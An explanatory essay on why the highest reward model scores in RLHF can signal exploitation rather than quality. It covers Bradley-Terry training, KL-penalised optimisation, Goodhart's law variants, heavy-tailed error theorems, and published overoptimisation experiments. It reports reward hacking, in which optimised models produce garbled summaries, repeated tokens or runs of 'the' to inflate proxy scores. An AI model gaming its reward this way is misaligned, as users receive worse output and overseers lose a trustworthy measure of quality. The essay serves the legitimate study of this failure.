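# Why the highest reward model scores can signal exploitation rather than quality

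## How reward models are trained and what the claim about top scores says

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which stands in for a person's opinion of how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because training requires far more opinions than people could supply. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

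A reward model's score is a proxy for true quality, which experimenters measure with human judges, checkable answers or a stronger model. The score and true quality agree often enough for RLHF to have produced the chat assistants now in use. But researchers often claim that this agreement breaks down for the highest scores, which often go to padded, over-formatted or nonsensical text unlike the reward model's training data. If that is right, an extremely high score is a warning sign, and anyone who optimises against the reward model should give it less weight.

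### From preference pairs to a score

Reward model training starts with preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a judge preferred. The judge may be a person, but in many public datasets it is a strong language model. UltraFeedback, one of the best known of these datasets, contains responses from 17 language models, with four responses per prompt.

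To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by head-to-head contests. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

Pr(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The loss on each pair is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

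The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 8 means nothing by itself.

The loss also goes nearly flat once the gap is large. Its gradient carries a factor of 1 − σ(gap), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, presents this as a benefit because training concentrates on the pairs whose scores are still close. The drawback is that the data hardly distinguish one large gap from another. A gap of 5 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99.3% and a gap of 10 to 99.995%, so widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on the pair only from 0.007 to 0.00005. But a procedure that maximises the score counts the extra five points in full. And because the loss never quite reaches zero, training keeps widening the gaps. *Bayesian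 Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, in which the predicted probabilities approach 1 and the score margins grow excessively.

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer uses the hidden state, a long list of numbers representing the text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The replacement is a single linear layer that multiplies each number in the final token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is the score, and the linear layer sets no upper limit on it.

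### Two ways of using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses from a language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No weights change, so with N at 16, the winner is the highest-scoring of sixteen ordinary responses from the language model.

Reinforcement learning alters the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Since this can carry the model a long way from where it began, the usual objective includes a penalty for distance:

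maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

Here p is the starting model, q is the model under training, and E is an average over prompts x and q's own responses y. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p. It is the average, over q's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under q divided by its probability under p, and it is zero if the two models are identical. β sets how heavily training penalizes that divergence.

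This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Define a new distribution by multiplying the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then rearranges, for each prompt, into −β times the KL divergence between q and that new distribution, plus a term that does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible q is

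q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimised model is the starting model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. Real training runs only approximate this, but the formula shows how strongly a high score can raise a response's probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response to a prompt is a million times rarer than another under the starting model. A score advantage of 1.4 is enough to make the rare response as likely as the other after optimisation, although under the Bradley-Terry model that advantage means only that a judge would prefer it four times in five. With an advantage of 3, the rare response becomes about ten million times likelier than the other. The effect is the same whether the higher score reflects quality or an error in the reward model.

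Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically ends at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N, and that a larger β limits this divergence but slows training. He describes overoptimisation as the pattern in which optimising the proxy first improves true quality and then harms it. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised language model keeps earning higher proxy scores, on new prompts as well as old ones, while those scores become a worse measure of what people wanted. One of his examples is a language model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Exploitation means getting a high proxy score through this sort of error instead of through quality.

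### What counts as unfamiliar text

The training distribution of a reward model is the range of prompts and responses that developers trained it on, and a response unlike those is out-of-distribution (OOD). That definition is hard to make precise for text. In practice, researchers mostly classify responses by the dataset they come from. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 2,000 held-out comparisons from the training dataset as in-distribution and a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, as OOD. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes new prompts from new sources of responses, which yields four test sets: both familiar, only the prompts new, only the responding models new, or both new.

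Neither scheme can settle whether one particular response is unfamiliar. For that there are at least three measures, and they measure different things.

One kind of rarity is low probability under the starting model, which the KL penalty controls. Any specific long answer is extremely improbable (300 tokens with a probability of one half each give about one in 10^90), so its probability is informative only when compared with those of other answers. The starting model often did not write the responses in the preference data, so a response can be ordinary for that model and still be unlike anything the judges compared.

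Distance from the preference data measures this more directly. The usual method is to run the response through the reward model and compare the resulting hidden state with those of training examples. The measured distance depends on the representation and on the point of comparison, since a response can be close to the average of the training data without being close to any actual example.

The last measure is ensemble disagreement, which is the spread of the scores that several separately trained reward models give to one response. The models should agree when the training data determine the score and disagree when they are extrapolating. But models with the same architecture and data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so a small spread can be misleading. In its summary of earlier work, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) credits ensembles with better robustness under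 distribution shift, but not with removing every exploitable blind spot.

These measures can disagree about the same responses. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model at three settings of β, using a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then compared its responses with UltraFeedback, the data used to train their three reward models. As β held the language model closer to its starting point, its responses moved closer to the average of the preference data, but ensemble disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. The evidence is weak, because three numbers would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and because Sahoo and colleagues elsewhere describe the same responses as lying outside the training distribution, which contradicts their own measurement. Still, the result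 is a reason to ask which measure someone is using when they call a top-scoring answer out-of-distribution.

### Why an unfamiliar response can get an extreme score

The training loss constrains score differences only between responses that someone sampled and compared. For other responses, the score is whatever the fitted weights produce. Suppose the output layer's weights have length one, and the hidden states of all the training responses, measured along the direction of those weights, fall between −3 and 3. The preference pairs roughly determine the ordering within that range. If a new response's hidden state lies at 12, the layer gives it a score of 12, even though no pair in the data provides evidence about whether such a response is good.

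Hong and colleagues split a reward model's score into three factors: the length, or norm, of the output layer's weight vector, the norm of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector starts with a norm of about 1 and, in their measurements, stays there through training, so the growth in scores has to come from the hidden states. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the distances between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily during training and became more spread out, with a lengthening tail of very large values. On unseen prompts and responses, the norms also shifted to a different range.

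To test whether this does harm, they used a gold reward model, which stands in for the human judge and makes true quality easy to measure. On new prompts answered by familiar language models, a reward model's rankings agreed with the gold model's at 0.705 on Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the language models were also new, agreement fell to 0.587. If there are no ties, that is a drop from about 85% of pairs ranked correctly to about 79%.

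Their evidence that the norms are to blame comes from varying the loss. A version that widens the margins further did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry loss, while a penalty that holds each batch's average score to zero shrank the spread of norms and gave the best agreement with the gold model. But a version that divides out the size of the scores did worse in every test, so the norm evidently carries some information about quality. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) criticises a related feature of the Bradley-Terry loss, its sensitivity to the distance between the two responses' representations, and proposes a normalised loss to correct it.

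Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model gains accuracy on familiar data while its accuracy on unseen data stagnates or falls. This is closer to overfitting than to the term's meaning elsewhere, which is a rise and then a fall in true quality. They also trained a language model against the plain reward model, and the gold score stalled in the second half of the run while the proxy score kept climbing. They write that this "could imply" that the reward signal is poor in the high-reward region, where the norms tend to be large, but they did not test this conjecture separately.

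### The claim in four steps

The argument from these mechanics to a distrust of top scores has four steps, and each of them can fail.

1. Optimisation moves outputs away from the training data. Judges compare responses from one distribution and the optimised model produces another, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the problem, possibly full of styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparisons. The move may be slight if the optimisation is weak, as with best-of-N at a small N. Developers can also follow the language model as it moves, by collecting new comparisons on its current responses. And a reward model can be wrong about perfectly familiar text, in which case exploitation needs no move at all.

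2. Scores out there are unreliable. How unreliable is a matter of degree. A reward model that still orders 79% of pairs correctly on responses from unfamiliar language models has lost some accuracy and kept most of it. Those responses came from ordinary chat models, though, and nobody had searched for them with the reward model's own score as the guide.

3. Selection keeps the errors that point upward. Some unfamiliar responses get absurdly low scores, and they never surface, because best-of-N discards them and reinforcement learning suppresses them. What survives is the response with the highest sum of quality and error. This needs only that the error vary from one candidate to the next (an equal error on all of them changes no ranking), and it holds just as well for independent error, the ordinary noise that has nothing to do with a response's quality, so an inflated top score is not yet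 proof of exploitation.

4. Beyond some level, a higher score is evidence of lower quality. This is much stronger than saying that top scores are too high. An inflated score may still belong to the best answer available, and true quality may go on rising with the score, only more slowly, or it may level off, as the gold score did for Hong and colleagues. For quality to fall, the responses that gain most from the reward model's errors have to be worse than the ones they push aside. Where quality merely rises more slowly or levels off, the case for discounting further gains in score survives, but there is no case for treating the highest-scoring answer as worse than the runner-up.

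## How discounting for exploitation differs from discounting for noise

There are two reasons to discount a very high score. One is noise, since picking the highest of many imperfect scores also favors lucky errors. The other is exploitation, since the score may come from a kind of response that the reward model overrates. Both are forms of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

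Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, named these two forms and two others, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of them. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. For example, a seven-foot basketball recruit is probably good, though not as good as height alone would suggest. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it.

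The responses that the starting model writes to a single prompt can show what each reason for discounting implies for the top scores. Each response has a proxy score S = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the error. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the randomness comes from which response the starting model happens to write. The error is independent of quality if knowing a response's quality doesn't help predict its error.

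### Noise with light tails

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normal, both with mean zero, and that their variances are a and b. The joint density of quality v and score s is then proportional to

exp(−v²/2a) · exp(−(s − v)²/2b).

For a fixed s this is a bell curve in v, and completing the square gives its centre:

E[V | S = s] = s · a/(a + b).

Expected quality is a fixed fraction of the score. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the fraction is 0.8, so a response that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.8, and one that scores 5 has an expected quality of 4. The overestimate grows from 0.2 to 1, but each additional point of score still raises expected quality by 0.8. In best-of-N, the top score averages about 1.77 at N = 16 and 3.24 at N = 1,000, so the expected quality of the top-scoring response rises from about 1.41 to 2.59.

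The right discount is to multiply every score by 0.8. This does not change the ranking, so best-of-N returns the same answer. In reinforcement learning, where the optimal model depends on the score only through r/β, it has the same effect as raising β by a quarter. The ranking changes only if the noise is larger for some responses than for others and the developer knows which. If a response scores 3.5 but its error variance is 0.8, the multiplier is one half and its expected quality is 1.75, less than the 2.4 expected of a response that scores 3 with the smaller error variance.

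Even in this harmless case, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.89 over all responses to about 0.47 among those scoring above 3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normal noise the correlation among selected responses goes to zero, though extremely slowly, as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the combination of vanishing correlation and rising quality "benign". A weak correlation among the top-scoring responses is therefore poor evidence of exploitation.

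### Noise with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. Very large values are rare, but far more common than under a normal curve.

To reach a score of t, a response of quality v needs an error of at least t − v. How strongly a high score indicates quality therefore depends on how much more likely a good response is to reach it than a mediocre one. Compare responses of quality 2 and quality 0 at a threshold of 10. If the error is standard normal, the better response is about 80 million times more likely to reach the threshold. If the chance of an error above x is x^(−3), it is only about twice as likely. At a threshold of 100, under the same x^(−3) distribution, it is only 6% more likely, so a score that high indicates a huge error and is almost no evidence of quality.

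Exponential error is the borderline case, because the better response's advantage is the same at every high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied this case with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that expected quality rises with the threshold up to 1 and is exactly constant above it. When they used an error whose density falls as x^(−3.5), expected quality rose, then dropped sharply, and ended at the average of unselected responses.

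Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Let V and X be independent and let V have a finite mean. Let X be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail: when the sum of two such errors is enormous, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, let the tail of V be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Then

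E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The proof sorts the responses that pass the threshold t by quality, using a margin h that grows slowly with t. Qualities below −h are already rare, and such responses need an even larger error to pass. Nearly all responses have qualities between −h and h, where the tail of the error distribution is so flat that passing the threshold hardly changes the mix. Between h and t − h, quality and error would both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one enormous error. Above t − h, quality would have to supply nearly all of the score, and its tail is too light for that. The responses that pass therefore have roughly the ordinary mix of qualities.

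The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. It comes from an analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task ends up not much worse than random on the old one, according to a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the subject. Selecting on a heavy-tailed score is likewise, in the limit, no better or worse than not selecting. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed, expected quality grows without bound, provided that quality has no upper limit and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t.

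Kwa and colleagues tested both theorems in a simulation of best-of-N. They drew quality from a normal distribution or a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. They drew independent errors from five distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 wherever one exists. They raised N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials at each value. With normal error, the winner's quality rose throughout. With lognormal or t-distributed error, it rose and then began to decline around N = 100 or 1,000 in five of six combinations. They put the sixth peak near 100,000, which is odd because that is beyond their largest N. With the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, quality never rose appreciably above zero. So independent noise can produce a rise followed by a fall, which is the usual picture of overoptimisation.

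A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the chance of a score above x is x^(−3) under the starting model, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead writes responses that score above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, the average still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, though they add that training will not necessarily produce such a model. If quality has a light tail, a divergence that small cannot noticeably raise average quality.

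Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of actual reward models have heavy tails. Error is hard to observe, so they looked at the scores, reasoning that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They used a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and another with 7 billion, Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B were also close to normally distributed. They then searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly. A language model that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points of average score. Restricting Llama to the highest-scoring 1 in roughly 600,000 of its own responses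 would produce the same divergence.

Quality falls under optimisation in experiments such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), although it should never fall if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute the mismatch to dependence between error and quality, since responses with large errors may activate features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They infer this by elimination from two fairly small reward models, and concede that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had them.

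### Exploits among the top scores

A small invented example shows how dependence works. Ordinary answers have scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their expected quality is 0.8 times the score, as in the light-tailed case above. One output in a thousand is an exploit. Exploits have scores with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and a quality of −2. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with score s is an exploit are

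(0.001/0.999) · exp(4s − 8),

and each further point of score multiplies them by about 55.

| Proxy score | Share of exploits | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.17 |
| 4 | 75% | −0.69 |
| 5 | 99% | −1.96 |

Expected quality peaks at a score just under 3 and falls back to the average by 3.83. Past the peak, multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help because it keeps the outputs in the same wrong order. An output that scores 5 should rank below one that scores 0.

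Best-of-N becomes more likely to select an exploit as N grows. The winner's expected quality rises from about 1.4 at N = 16 to 1.7 at N = 100, then falls to roughly 0.2 at N = 1,000 and nearly −2 at N = 10,000. In reinforcement learning, the share of exploits depends on β. Reweighting every output by exp(s/β) makes the odds of an exploit roughly 0.001 · exp(4/β), so exploits make up 5% of the optimised model's outputs at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.5, where the average quality is −1.1.

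These figures depend entirely on the assumed rate of exploits and the gap, d, between the mean scores of exploits and ordinary answers. Exploits become the majority at a score of about d/2 + ln(1/rate)/d. With a gap of 4 and a rate of one in a thousand, this threshold is 3.7. If exploits are one in a million, it rises to about 5.5. If they are one in a thousand but average only one point above ordinary answers, it is 7.4, a score that best-of-N would practically never reach. The example shows that a tiny minority of bad outputs can make up most of the top scores, but not that this happens in any actual reward model.

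The example also doesn't need a heavy tail. A mixture of two normal curves has a light tail, and a sample of 16,000 scores would contain about 16 exploits, which would be easy to miss in a histogram. So the tail measurements on Starling, even if correct, are not evidence against exploitation.

Heavy-tailed error is the problem when error is independent of quality, but when the two are dependent, a lighter tail can be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi built a case in which low-quality outputs tend to get the large errors, average quality is 1, and the lowest possible quality is 0. As the score threshold m rises, expected quality falls towards 0 in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail on the error. With b = 3 and the smallest possible error set at 1, a threshold of 10 leaves an expected quality of about 0.01. In this case, a lighter tail makes a high score harder to reach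 by luck, so a high score is more likely to come from an output on which the reward model errs badly.

### Why a worse-than-average top rules out independent error

Quality fell below average in the example with exploits, but only returned to the average with heavy-tailed noise. A short proof shows that this difference holds for independent errors of any kind.

Keep every response that scores at least t. A response of quality v passes if its error is at least t − v. Call the chance of that g(v). Because the error is independent of quality, it has the same distribution at every v, so g(v) can only rise or stay level as v rises. Now draw two responses separately, with qualities V and V′. The product (V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′)) is never negative, since the response with the higher quality never has the lower chance of passing. Its average is 2(E[V g(V)] − E[V] E[g(V)]), so that cannot be negative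 either. Dividing by E[g(V)] gives

E[V | S ≥ t] = E[V g(V)] / E[g(V)] ≥ E[V].

The selected responses are at least as good on average as the unselected ones. This is true whatever the shape of the tails, and even if the error doesn't average zero. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point for normally distributed noise. Kwa and colleagues prove their theorem on light tails partly by using the fact that higher-quality responses are more likely to be selected.

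The same proof applies to best-of-N. Let g(v) be the chance that a candidate of quality v beats the N − 1 others. g(v) also can only rise with v, and the rest of the proof is the same.

In reinforcement learning, the optimal model weights each response by exp(S/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent and exp(X/β) has a finite average, that average appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the expected quality, and cancels. The optimised model therefore has exactly the average quality that an error-free reward model would have given at the same β, but the noise increases its KL divergence.

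If people judge the top-scoring answers worse than a random sample of answers to the same prompts, independent error cannot be the reason, unless the sample is small and the result is bad luck. The comparison has to be with unselected answers, because the simulations with heavy-tailed noise showed that independent error can also make quality fall from a peak. Independent error can also make answers within a narrow band of scores worse than average. Suppose quality is −1 or 1 and the error is 0 or 3, each with equal chance and independently. Every response that scores exactly 2 has quality −1, while those scoring 1 have quality 1. But the responses scoring 2 or more still average zero, the same as the whole population. In reinforcement learning, an unstable training run can also damage the model for reasons unrelated to the reward model's errors.

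A reward model can fail this test even if it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the score is exact, except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where the score has normal noise. At high thresholds, almost every response that passes comes from the noisy band, so expected quality approaches 1 as the threshold rises, although quality itself has no upper limit. (They give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among noisy responses the better ones need smaller errors to pass.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a much worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have a slightly heavier tail for worse outputs. Expected quality then goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

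Kwa and colleagues also present an experiment as a demonstration of heavy-tailed error, though it illustrates dependence at least as well. They trained a language model with a billion parameters, using a reward model's score as true quality and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a divergence of 0.5. The proxy score passed a billion, and the responses turned into long runs of "the". Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this. If the error had been independent of quality, the text would have stayed about as good as it was at the start, but here repeating "the" both raised the score and ruined the text.

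### Bias inside the training distribution

Top-scoring outputs that are worse than average show that the reward model's error depends on the output, but not that those outputs were unlike its training data. A reward model can also learn a bias from that data. Gao and colleagues suggest that if informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better. They class this as causal Goodhart, one of Garrabrant's other two forms, and expect it to look like the regressional form in their experiments. But if padding also makes answers worse, quality can fall below average at lengths that are common in the training data.

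Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for correlated normal variables gives an exact case. If the covariance of quality and error is c, expected quality is the score multiplied by

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so higher scores go with lower quality even without a heavy tail or a change in the relation at some score. This reward model would be easy to catch because the slope is the same at every score, so it would also misrank ordinary held-out pairs. A bias that matters only for some prompts, or only for answers past a certain length, could make the highest scores misleading while barely reducing average accuracy.

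Correcting a learned preference for length requires comparisons in which the longer answer is not always better, and developers can build these from familiar kinds of answers. Correcting a failure on unfamiliar text usually requires new comparisons of the optimised model's own outputs.

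## Summaries and simulated judges: quality falls as the score keeps rising

OpenAI researchers gave an early demonstration that people can come to dislike what a reward model scores highly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and hired labellers compared the summaries.

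"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far language models could be optimised against a reward model by training several against one with 1.3 billion parameters, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. Labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its score was "anti-correlated with human preferences".

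Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from a model at a KL divergence of 250. The summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight contain the misspelled phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and the word "dumbass", whether the post is about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent or old scars. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

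Independent error explains this poorly. If errors were unrelated to a summary's features, no single style would earn a high score on post after post, and reinforcement learning would have no mannerism to learn. Independent error also can't explain why the summaries look clearly worse than the plain, readable ones that ordinary supervised models wrote in the same project.

The summaries were also unlike the reward model's training data. Only about 9,000 of its about 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a model already optimised against an earlier reward model. The most heavily optimised of those models had a KL divergence of 3.2 from its starting model. For their final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues added comparisons of summaries from models optimised against the earlier one, at divergences up to 19. The language models they recommended had divergences of 14 and 18. The larger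 final reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger of these.

A score can also fail under optimisation simply because it measures the wrong thing. Quality rose and then fell when summaries were selected by ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary, and it peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE has no training data to move away from, so unfamiliar text can't explain the fall.

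### A reward model in place of the judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, so the labels contained no random mistakes. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N with N up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

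They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero. A negative average gold score would therefore mean that optimisation had made the responses worse than a random sample from the starting model.

Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the averages:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
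- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and each reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

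The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. Its height there is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the value of d at the peak determines N.

In an invented example, α = 1, β = 0.25, and the proxy score rises as 1.3d. Quality peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or N of about 147.

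| N | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Shortfall from slope | Shortfall from β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.11 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 2.50 |

Between N = 147 and N = 60,000, the proxy score rises by 1.5 points and the gold score loses a third of its gain. But the selected responses are still much better than average. The gold score returns to zero only when d is twice its value at the peak. The KL divergence is then four times its value at the peak, which here would take 24 million samples. If the formula holds, the gold score for a reward model in the experiment could have reached zero by N = 60,000 only if it had peaked before about N = 32. Heavy-tailed independent error could also produce this kind of fall.

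With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a much higher KL divergence. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is about as high as in the best-of-N example, but it comes at a KL divergence of 16. The gold score falls back to zero at 122, about half the divergence of the model that wrote the gymnastics summary. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

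The exact shape of the curve is weak evidence about the mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, from the same family as the best-of-N formula, had a similar error.

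### Which part of the shortfall is noise

Gao and colleagues link noise to the gap between the proxy score's slope and α, not to α itself. If the proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, normally distributed, independent error makes the gold score rise in a flatter straight line. In the invented example, the two slopes are 1.3 and 1, and their difference produces the "shortfall from slope" in the table.

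The β term bends the gold curve downwards, and they expect it to come mostly from the reward model's failures on out-of-distribution text. They did not measure how unfamiliar any response was, but inferred this from the fall in the gold score. Normally distributed noise cannot produce that fall, though they acknowledge that noise with another distribution might. They also found the proxy scores hard to model, and a straight line extrapolated poorly, so the split between the two terms is rough.

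The effect of reward model size fits their interpretation. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly as reward models grew, with β falling. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model appeared in β. A larger language model, having started with a higher gold score, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

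More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh judgements would improve the result. Suppose developers divide a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model on current responses before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. In the reinforcement learning example, using three stages would raise the final score from zero to about 3. The shortfall due to noise would stay the same. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

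The best-of-N winner may be one response in 60,000, from a part of the distribution where the reward models had little training data. Calling it out-of-distribution is not quite accurate, because the training pairs came from the same language model that best-of-N samples from.

One of the paper's examples shows how ordinary such winners can look. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the reward model has 12 million parameters. At N = 10 the winner is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to 1,000 the winner is a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it is a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The tornado and pothole answers are wrong but fluent, unlike the garbled summaries from reinforcement learning. The gold model also scores the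 pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a person. The paper notes that single prompts do not follow the average trend cleanly.

### What ensembles can average out

Researchers can use ensembles of reward models to test where the errors come from. Suppose that reward model i gives a response the score V + C + eᵢ, where V is true quality, C is an error that all the reward models share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. If the individual errors are unrelated, averaging five models cuts their variance to a fifth. If they are also normally distributed, taking the lowest of the five scores subtracts about 1.16 standard deviations on average. It therefore penalises the responses on which the models disagree most, but neither method removes the shared error C.

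Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the simulated-judge experiment with open models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They compared scoring by the ensemble's average, its minimum, and its average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

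In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its members kept the gold score from falling, with or without flipped labels. Averaging the members' scores did so only with clean labels. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final gold scores by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

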